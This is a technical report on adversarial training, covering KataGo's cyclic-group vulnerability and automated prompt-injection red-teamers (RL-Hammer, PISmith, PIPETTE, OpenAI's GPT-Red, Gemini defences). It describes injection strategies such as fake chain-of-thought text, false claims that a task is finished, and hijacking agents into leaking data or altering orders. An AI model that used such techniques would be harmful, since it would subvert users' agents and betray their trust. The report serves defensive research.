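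Any successful attack gives an upper bound on C. The May 2024 network lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits to an attacker trained with 9% as much compute, so its relative robustness at p = 0.5 was at most 9%. For d₉ at 4,096 visits, the bound from a₉ is 26%. These figures don't prove that d₉ was harder to attack, since both are upper bounds. This definition is close to the count of attack training steps that Czempin and Gleave used, but it measures the attacker's computation, which also depends on how much search each training game requires.

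The third definition, inference-compute robustness, concerns how quickly the defender's win rate rises as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly the same defender improves against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If extra search helps much less against an attacker than against the copy, the defender can't efficiently correct its mistakes by searching more. All the defended networks failed this test against their strongest attackers. But d₉ did fairly well against the atari attacker, and the December 2023 network did fairly well against the gift attacker, even though both attacks exposed failures under the other two definitions.

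### Signs that the training helped

The benefit is clearest when d₉ searches deeply. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker beat the undefended network in 97% of games, whereas the atari and stalling attackers beat d₉ in 4% and 5%. Tseng and colleagues kept training both, but the attackers' win rates levelled off, whereas the original attacker had quickly progressed from beating shallow search to beating deep search. Even a₉, the strongest attacker against d₉, won a smaller share of games when d₉ used 65,536 visits than the original attacker had won when the undefended network used ten million.

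At shallow search, the defence did not make the network harder to exploit. The atari attacker needed about 500 GPU-days to win more than 60% of games against d₉ at 256 visits, which is less compute than the original attacker needed to exploit the undefended network.

Wu's training on hand-picked positions may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The original attacker varied the shape of its ring, while the one trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same interior shape every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo had fewer weaknesses left, so the attacker had to be more precise. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce this attack by hand at 512 visits.

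The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to an easier attack, however. Pelrine tried the larger ring that the May 2024 attacker had discovered, and won on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. The narrow shape therefore reflected the attack that one attacker happened to find at least as much as the limits of the defence.

An attack trained against one defence could also work against the other. Although a₉ had trained only against d₉, it beat the December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. By contrast, the cyclic attacker trained against the December network won only 5% of games against d₉ at 256 visits. The nine rounds seem to have protected d₉ against some attacks that were not in its training, but not against every ring a new attacker could find.

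### Whether the network's design is to blame

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn to use a local rule to judge whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Other Go programs with the same weakness also used convolutional networks.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a design in which every layer can combine information from the whole board. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. A cyclic attacker fine-tuned against it still won 78% of games at that number of visits. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

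Size was probably not the main obstacle. Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring on an 11 × 11 board in a position that was winning for black. At 512 visits, the transformer gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave white 1.7%. They concluded that the convolutional design was not the cause, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might still do better. They now suspect self-play, because playing only against identical opponents gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

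*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack, the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network to 23.91% for the hybrid. A network's design may therefore affect how badly it misjudges rings. But recorded games are a fixed test, like the old attacker that KataGo learned to beat, and an attacker trained against the hybrid could do better.

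### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues saw a possible way forward because a defender needs little compute to learn to beat any fixed attack. If researchers could produce attacks much faster, a large enough collection might cover everything that matters. The nine rounds ended because the compute for attacks ran out, while the defence steps still needed little. Tseng and colleagues also suggested finding training methods that generalize better from each attack, or using game-theory methods that search for an equilibrium between many strategies.

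Wu's account of cyclic positions gives a reason to doubt that a collection of attacks could be complete. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he listed ways these positions vary, including the size of the ring, the empty points around each group, whether the ring contains secure space of its own, and whether the group inside can survive. There are many combinations, and self-play rarely produces any of them. He expects each attacker to find one or two of the many flaws, more or less by chance, and then stop searching because it is already winning.

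In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published by March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because he has kept adding examples by hand. He still called the underlying problem unsolved. He said that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, but the network needs examples of nearly every variation and still fails on rare combinations.

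KataGo also switched to transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is evidence of better ordinary play, which never protected earlier versions from cyclic attacks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested was vulnerable, but it was much weaker than the new networks, so that result doesn't settle whether they are vulnerable too. Training an attacker against the new networks would test this directly.

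## Two automated red-teamers and the defenders trained on their attacks

The Go experiments left it unclear whether a defender learns anything useful from an attacker that has got stuck. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues examined a related question about language models, whether the attacker that succeeds more often is also the better one to train against. They compared two automated red-teamers, programs that learn to write prompt injections. Against one small model, PISmith succeeded on about twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer. But after reinforcement learning, the copy of that model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. The test was small, and a different retraining method reversed the order. The result suggests that a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee good training data, but it is weaker evidence that a high rate makes the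 data worse.

The defenders were agents, language models that use tools such as email and online banking to carry out a user's task. The attacker controls some of the text that a tool returns and plants an instruction in it. A good defender ignores that instruction and still finishes the user's task, which usually requires reading the rest of the text. An agent that stops whenever something looks suspicious avoids the attack but leaves the task unfinished.

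### From successful attacks to a retrained model

He and colleagues followed the purple-teaming procedure described at the start of the report. They trained each red-teamer against a frozen base model, then retrained that model on every injection that had worked. Each red-teamer is a language model that receives an injection task (what the attacker wants done) and writes candidate injections.

Both red-teamers learn by comparing several candidates written for the same task. A candidate earns a reward r of 1 if the agent carries out the injection task and 0 if it doesn't. Its weight in the next update is

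A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

If 2 of 16 candidates succeed, each success gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so the red-teamer becomes more likely to write text like the two successes. If all 16 fail, as often happens when the target has a strong defence, every weight is zero and the red-teamer learns nothing.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, which gets around the problem by attacking an easy target and a hard one at the same time. Strategies it learns on the easy target sometimes work on the hard one. PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) attacks only the hard target. While successes are rare, it gives them extra weight and adds a bonus for unpredictable word choice so that it keeps trying new text. In its developers' tests against Meta-SecAlign-8B,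 a model trained to resist prompt injection, PISmith succeeded in an average of 87% of single attempts across 13 benchmarks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues retrained the base model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they recorded what the model did when there was no injection and trained it to take the same actions when there was one. In reinforcement learning, they let the model act for itself and gave it the reward

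U × (1 − I),

where U is 1 if it finished the user's task and I is 1 if it carried out the injection task. Only an agent that does the first without the second earns anything.

### Forty test tasks

The red-teamers trained on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. Each pair combines a user task with an injection task. The base models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, small models with public weights. He and colleagues tested on 40 pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, ten each from its banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks.

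They attacked every retrained model with three methods that were not used in its training. The first was a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. The other two were searches in which one language model rewrites an injection using another model's scores for earlier attempts. Tree search keeps and extends the most promising versions, for up to 250 attempts per pair. Genetic search alters and recombines versions over 31 generations of eight. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

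| Base model | Retraining | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith had broken 68.75% of the training pairs at least once and supplied 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer had broken 33.39% and supplied 4,282, although it wrote twice as many candidates per pair. On Llama-8B, PISmith had broken 27.32% and supplied 1,783 injections, while RL-Hammer had broken 25.18% and supplied 1,671. The attackers were too close on Llama-8B to show much about whether training on a better attacker's injections produces a better defender. Only the Qwen3-4B comparison tests this properly,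 and its results conflict.

### How much 19 against 11 can show

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, called 19 hijacked tasks against 11 "a small test". The difference is 20 percentage points. If we treat the two results as independent samples, its standard error is

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106,

or about 10.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +41 points, so it just includes zero. The other three differences are only one or two tasks each.

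The samples weren't independent, because both models faced the same 40 pairs. The standard error of the difference would be about 6 points if the PISmith-trained model lost all 11 pairs that the other model lost plus eight more, and about 13 if the two models lost entirely different pairs. We can't tell from the totals which figure is closer to the truth. Neither calculation accounts for the variation between training runs, which was large in several of the robot and image experiments.

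He and colleagues also selected the 40 pairs rather than sampling them at random. Each search needs about 250 runs of the agent per pair, so they chose pairs where a fixed attack had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, preferring those where the agent had also finished the user's task. They describe the result as a stress test. The 47.5% rate on these pairs doesn't mean that attackers would succeed nearly half the time on AgentDojo as a whole.

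Retraining on either red-teamer's attacks may not have helped Llama-8B against the searches. Before any retraining, tree search hijacked it on 3 of the same 40 pairs and genetic search on 7. After reinforcement learning, the most successful attack hijacked it on 10 or 11. Either the searches had become more successful, or the higher figures came from the fixed attack.

### Mode collapse

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse, in which a red-teamer finds one strategy that works and repeats it in different wordings. One such strategy is to tell the agent that it has already finished the user's task. The reward formula encourages mode collapse because it gives the same reward for the first success of a kind as for the thousandth. A red-teamer can then break many more tasks without showing the defender anything new.

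Wen and colleagues had seen the same behavior in RL-Hammer. Each training run tended to settle on one strategy, though the strategy differed between runs. Sometimes a fixed opening and closing sentence could have replaced the red-teamer. The researchers tried rewarding variety. A reward for using different words cut a standard measure of word overlap between attacks from 0.56 to 0.02, and the attacks still succeeded every time. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same idea with different capitalization and phrasing. With a reward based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, the red-teamer put irrelevant questions in front of the same injection.

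PISmith's bonus for unpredictable word choice has a similar weakness, since an attack's wording can change a great deal while its strategy stays the same. The bonus also shrinks to a small base value once enough attacks succeed. Yin and colleagues designed it to stop the red-teamer from settling before it found an attack that worked well, and removing it in their ablation tests cut the success rate from 87% to 9%. They did not design it to make the red-teamer look for a second strategy.

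*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found similar narrowing in jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and tries to get a harmful answer. Tava trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs. By the end, the embeddings of attacks written for the same request were 37–39% less spread out than the untrained attacker's. Meanwhile, the success rate of first attempts against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late.

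Part of Tava's decline came from the attacks getting longer, and adjusting for length reduced the decline to 28–32%. Tava also decided when to stop training after seeing some of the results. The study doesn't include a run against a frozen defender, so it can't show whether training the two together caused the narrowing.

Success rate and variety of strategies can also conflict within a single attack method. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) ran two versions of the same attacker for 529 attempts per task. One refined an injection known to work well, and broke 67.0% of tasks using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. The other tried every type of technique in turn, and broke 42.9% of tasks using 31 techniques. A developer who wanted training data might reasonably prefer the second version. OpenAI trains GPT-Red against many defenders at once partly to keep its attacks varied.

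### Measuring strategies instead of wording

To test whether the red-teamers had collapsed, He and colleagues needed a measure that ignores wording. They adapted one from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a paper on jailbreaks. A language model reads each successful injection and describes, without mentioning the particular task, how it redirects the agent. One injection may produce several descriptions. The program turns each description into an embedding and then learns a strategy dictionary of 32 entries by minimizing

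½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · (sum of the absolute values in Γ).

The columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D are the dictionary entries, and Γ gives the amount of each entry in each description. The first term penalizes a poor match, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and α sets the weight of the second penalty. The result is a short list of recurring strategies that combine to reproduce the descriptions.

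To score a new injection, the program finds the dictionary entries that best reproduce its description and passes the top five to another language model. That model rates from 1 to 5 how completely these entries explain how the injection works. The explainability score is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It should be near 1 for an old strategy in new words and near 0 for a strategy missing from the dictionary.

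He et al. built a new dictionary after every 25 training steps from all the successful injections so far, and used it to score the fixed attack from their test set. If a red-teamer keeps finding strategies that this attack also uses, the score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two dictionaries.

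This supports the claim that later successes added little. It doesn't explain why PISmith's attacks were worse training data than RL-Hammer's in the largest comparison, since coverage had stopped growing for both red-teamers. The score also measures coverage of only one type of attack, and nobody has checked the language model that assigns it against human judgement. He and colleagues say they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause.

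Some earlier evidence suggests that training on repetitive attacks can make a defender more vulnerable. The same team argued in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) that generating more attacks doesn't necessarily add more strategies. Damianakis and Psounis cite one of that paper's experiments, in which training on extra attacks clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. The same four researchers ran both studies, so this isn't independent confirmation.

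### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE-Red, the team's own red-teamer, gets an additional reward of

S × (1 − explainability score),

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns only 0.1. One with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however strange it is, so the red-teamer can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old entries, so returning to an earlier strategy doesn't pay either. This guards against the cycling seen in rock, paper, scissors.

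PIPETTE-Red's explainability score on the unseen attack reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. Models retrained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks did better than the others in all four settings. After reinforcement learning, the most successful attack hijacked Qwen3-4B on 8 of the 40 pairs and Llama-8B on 4. After supervised fine-tuning, the counts were 1 and 2, respectively.

PIPETTE-Red was also the most successful attacker in training, breaking 70.54% of pairs on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B, so the best attacker was the best one to train against in this comparison. PISmith's success rate on Qwen3-4B was nearly as high, at 68.75%, but 19 test pairs were broken after reinforcement learning on its attacks, compared with 8 after reinforcement learning on PIPETTE-Red's.

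The new strategy reward may not explain all of the improvement. PIPETTE-Red trained on 12 task pairs per step, and the other two trained on four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red drew each of the 560 pairs about five times on average, while the others drew each pair fewer than two times. More varied practice could improve the training data by itself. Running PIPETTE-Red without the strategy reward and with everything else unchanged would separate the two effects, but the study's ablation tests cover only the retraining stage.

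### The cost in ordinary tasks

Retraining on attacks can make an agent worse at its normal work. He and colleagues gave each model AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with no injections. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Base model | Before retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks, reinforcement learning | PISmith's attacks, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer's attacks, fine-tuning | PISmith's attacks, fine-tuning |
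| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.86% | 54.64% | 60.82% | 49.48% | 53.61% |
| Llama-8B | 40.21% | 29.90% | 25.77% | 15.46% | 16.49% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the lower hijacking rates in the earlier table, but it also reduced task completion more. Llama-8B completed 39 of the 97 tasks before fine-tuning and only 15 or 16 after. An agent that can barely carry out a user's instructions may also fail to carry out an attacker's, so some of its apparent robustness could be due to this loss of ability.

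The same problem complicates the main result. The Qwen3-4B model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, but it lost only one ordinary task out of 97, while the other lost seven. Some of the 20-point difference in hijacking may arise because the PISmith-trained model was more capable, rather than because PISmith's attacks were worse for training.

He and colleagues blame part of the loss on the single reward given at the end of each task. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task scores 0, exactly like one that obeys the attacker, though the two need different corrections. Their retraining method, PIPETTE-Blue, adds two kinds of feedback. It trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It also scores every token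 (a word or part of a word) that the agent writes:

token reward = log( probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to obey it ).

A positive value means the token fits an agent that ignores the attack. Developers can calculate the value only in training, when they know exactly which text is the injection.

After ordinary reinforcement learning against PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 59.79% of tasks. With the same attacks, adding the checks raised this to 60.82%, and adding the token reward raised it to 64.95%, three tasks more than the original model. Llama-8B finished at 41.24%, one task more than before. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the large losses had gone.

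### PIPETTE under attack

He and colleagues tested the full method against five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo pairs. The average attack success rate fell from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% on Llama-8B. The agents also still completed user tasks under attack. Qwen3-4B, for example, completed 58.10% of them against the fixed attack that imitates conversation formatting. With PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious text, fewer of these attacks succeeded (0.24% compared with 1.43%), but the agent completed only 16.19% of its tasks.

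The searches were a harder test, also run on the 40 vulnerable pairs. The table compares each model before and after PIPETTE. It also includes the existing trained defences that were available, Meta-SecAlign for Llama-8B and SecOPD for Qwen3.6-27B. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B against injections.

| Model | Search | No added defence | Existing defence | PIPETTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
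| Llama-8B | Tree | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-8B | Genetic | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Tree | 40.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Tree | 50.0% | – | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Genetic | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

The reductions on the two larger models are too big to be chance. On GPT-OSS-20B, genetic search hijacked 37 of 40 pairs before retraining and 4 after. The training and test benchmarks overlap somewhat. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools and some kinds of attacker goal, but no individual task appears in both.

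The choice of attackers limits how much these results can be trusted. He and colleagues assume that a real attacker would know how the defence works, but they ran both searches with the published prompts, which contain no instructions about PIPETTE. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and each search stopped after about 250 attempts.

A model's resistance to a search may also be a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker trained against it. On InjecAgent, a simpler set of agent tasks, Yin and colleagues found that tree search hijacked Meta-SecAlign-8B in 3% of cases. PISmith, trained against the same model, succeeded in 99%. *Heads of Security* (2026) runs this kind of test, using RL-Hammer to train a new attacker against each defended model. By contrast, He and colleagues trained PISmith and RL-Hammer only against the undefended models, not against a finished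 PIPETTE defender.

They leave further rounds of attack and retraining to future work, and acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model. They also suggest that a new red-teamer might succeed too rarely against PIPETTE to learn anything. That is possible, but RL-Hammer also trains against an easy second target, and PISmith gives extra weight to rare successes, both to handle defenders that block almost everything at first.

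## GPT-Red and the models OpenAI trained against it

He and his colleagues worked with small models and did not train a new attacker against their finished defence. OpenAI has run the same kind of procedure at a far larger scale. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained. Its training took about as much computation as OpenAI normally uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then used GPT-Red again to measure the trained model's robustness.

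GPT-5.6 does much better on these tests than earlier OpenAI models. It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to other attackers. Several of the tests used elements that had been kept out of training, but OpenAI did not report training a new attacker against the finished model for any of them. On one outside benchmark, the flagship version of GPT-5.6 did about as well as its predecessor.

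### The Atlas browser loop

OpenAI built a forerunner of GPT-Red for its Atlas web browser, whose agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this forerunner, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against the agent. Before committing to an injection, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could then revise the draft and try again.

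One of its attacks was an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent, focusing on the attacks that still worked, and had released the new version to all Atlas users by late December 2025. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

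OpenAI argued that its attacker had an advantage over outsiders because it could read the agent's hidden reasoning, which might let OpenAI find new attacks first. But OpenAI gave no success rates for the retrained agent, and it expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play alongside a group of defenders. Each round has five steps:

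1. The program chooses a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak a password.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them out on the defender.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Its earlier attempts don't count.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, in which case it earns nothing.
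5. The program inserts a valid attack, the defender continues its task from that point, and both models learn from the outcome.

In the second step, GPT-Red writes a draft to a file and passes it to a query tool. The tool runs the defender on the draft and reports what the defender did, often including the probability the defender gave to each token. GPT-Red can edit the file and query again, or write code that tests many variants at once. In an experiment with an attacker that had no special training, revising one attack from query to query worked better than using the same number of queries on unrelated attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

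The checks in step four prevent GPT-Red from succeeding with invalid attacks. For example, an outsider may control the text of a web page but not the format in which a search tool returns it, so an attack that changes the format is invalid. Some checks are ordinary code and others use language models as judges.

GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. The tasks are mostly OpenAI's existing training tasks in browsing, email, function calling and coding, with a slot added for the attacker's text. This gives the attacker a wide range of settings without anyone writing new ones by hand.

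### Several defenders instead of one

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse: it used only one narrow class of attacks, because that was enough to beat its only opponent. OpenAI addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. The attacker then does better by finding each defender's weaknesses.

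Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders and replaying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Some attacks failed on the other models, so GPT-Red had tailored at least some of them to a particular defender. But an attack can fail on a second model because of its wording or its underlying idea, so the test doesn't show how many different strategies GPT-Red found.

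OpenAI argues that a stronger and more varied attacker reduces the overfitting caused by training on a fixed collection of attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested this on a smaller model by training defenders against either self-play or frozen attackers, both with and without the query tool. The defenders that faced self-play attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

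OpenAI also tested attackers from different stages of a run against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, including old ones. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but worse at beating others. These results support OpenAI's approach over the usual alternatives. They are weaker evidence about attackers from outside OpenAI, because five of the six held-out tests in the comparison of defenders seem to have come from OpenAI's own trained attackers, which could favour a defender trained against the same kind of opponent.

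### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which contestants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in outside material such as emails, documents and code. The paper's lead authors work at Gray Swan, an AI security company, and their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

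OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human attacks and let GPT-Red write new ones. OpenAI's blog post *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Part of the difference comes from the query tool. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without querying the defender. It did much better once it could send queries, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

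GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside OpenAI's training environments, against an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks. A chain of thought is the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem. The attack imitates those notes so that the defender treats a planted conclusion as one it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found the same attack independently. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) adds that a team with no connection to OpenAI contacted the magazine after the article appeared. People outside the company can therefore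 find at least one of the attacks that GPT-Red discovered.

### What each test of GPT-5.6 held out

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its models up to GPT-5.5. It used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training only after GPT-Red's own training was complete. Wallace and colleagues do not report training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6. In the tests where GPT-Red adapted to GPT-5.6, it did so by querying the model.

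| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Could the attacks adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest half of a set of attacks | GPT-Red | No | Part of the 50–89% range below |
| Held-out datasets, and all agentic coding | OpenAI's red-teaming | No | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks |
| New exercise in the competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes, by queries | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
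| Attacks saved from the 2025 competition | People | No | No confirmed success |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | A specialized OpenAI attacker | No | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | Yes, by queries | 0.05% succeeded |

For the strongest-half test, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had worked against a defender. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 could not pass by memorizing particular attacks, and the test was harder than the training. But the same attacker wrote both halves and probably used many of the same strategies in each. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red never tries is missing from both the training and the test.

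OpenAI also kept one dataset out of training in each broad area, such as web search, and excluded all agentic coding, in which the model works on software with access to files and other tools. A model that resists coding attacks without having trained on any must have learned something that applies beyond the tasks it practised. This is some of the better evidence that GPT-Red's training generalizes, although it concerns new tasks more than new attackers. Performance at the low end of the range was also far from secure. Wallace and colleagues point out that ambiguous tasks and grading errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some of these tests, so they may account for part of the shortfall.

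The human attacks are useful because GPT-Red had no part in writing them. When OpenAI replayed them, GPT-5.6 resisted every one; a single apparent success turned out on inspection to be a grading error. But the contestants had revised their attacks in 2025 in response to the models they were attacking then, months before GPT-5.6 came out, so they couldn't see how GPT-5.6 responded and try something else.

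OpenAI's results show that a model can score perfectly on known attacks and still be vulnerable to others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of known injections delivered through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on this test and GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000, yet GPT-5.5 was among the models that GPT-Red reliably broke. On a harder set of known attacks, aimed at search and function calling, GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, scored 0.910.

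On fake chain-of-thought attacks, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI collected these attacks from an attacker that specialized in them. GPT-Red also writes attacks of this kind, so GPT-5.6 had probably seen many in training. The fix clearly worked against a serious known attack, but the result doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would handle a different kind of attack. GPT-5.1 is also a distant baseline, because OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors with GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the blog post), and changed much else before GPT-5.6.

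The new exercise was OpenAI's most demanding test. GPT-Red attacked each model in the competition scenarios, which differed from the ones it had trained on, and could revise its attacks based on GPT-5.6's responses. OpenAI also switched off its products' filters and other safeguards, which made the test harsher than real use in that respect. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

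GPT-Red adapted its attacks in this exercise, but it was still the adversary GPT-5.6 had been trained against. FGSM also recomputed its attack for every new version of an image classifier, and the classifiers still learned to resist FGSM in particular. If GPT-5.6 has learned to recognize the approaches GPT-Red tends to try, GPT-Red could keep revising its attacks without success, while an attacker that tries other approaches might succeed quickly. The direct test, in which a chat user tries to override the developer's instructions, has the same limitation. GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate shows only that it has almost stopped finding this kind of failure.

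Training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 would be more informative. KataGo's May 2024 network almost always beat the old attackers, then lost most of its games to one that had trained further against it. OpenAI plans a step of this kind, since Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker. That next attacker's success rate against GPT-5.6 would help show how much of the current result depends on the July 2026 version of GPT-Red.

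### Attempts and scenarios

The result of the new exercise also depends on how OpenAI counts successes. The August 2026 addition to the system card defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by total queries to the defender. If GPT-Red fails nine times in a scenario and succeeds on the tenth try, its success rate is 10%, even though it has broken the scenario.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of indirect injection queries succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, or about one in 27. We can't tell from this figure whether GPT-Red eventually broke most scenarios or broke a few repeatedly. We also can't compare it with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because that is a share of scenarios, not queries.

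The success rate per attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a Gray Swan test of an older Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the chance of at least one success was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini

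Google DeepMind had already published a test that shows what replaying old attacks can miss. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 on injections, then reran their attack methods from scratch against the finished model. Two of the researchers, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, later worked on GPT-Red.

The attacker in this study plants text in something Gemini will read, such as an email, and tries to make it send the user's private information to the attacker. Each of the three attack methods searches for one piece of text that works across many different conversations, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had asked or what the private information looked like. Tree search and an actor-critic method produce ordinary sentences, while beam search adds strings of seemingly random tokens. Against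 an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one method succeeded on more than 70% of test cases in every setting, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to find.

Shi and colleagues built the training data by using these methods to produce a first set of attacks, then generating thousands more from it. They paired each successful attack with a response in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They also used different tools for training and testing. For example, the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

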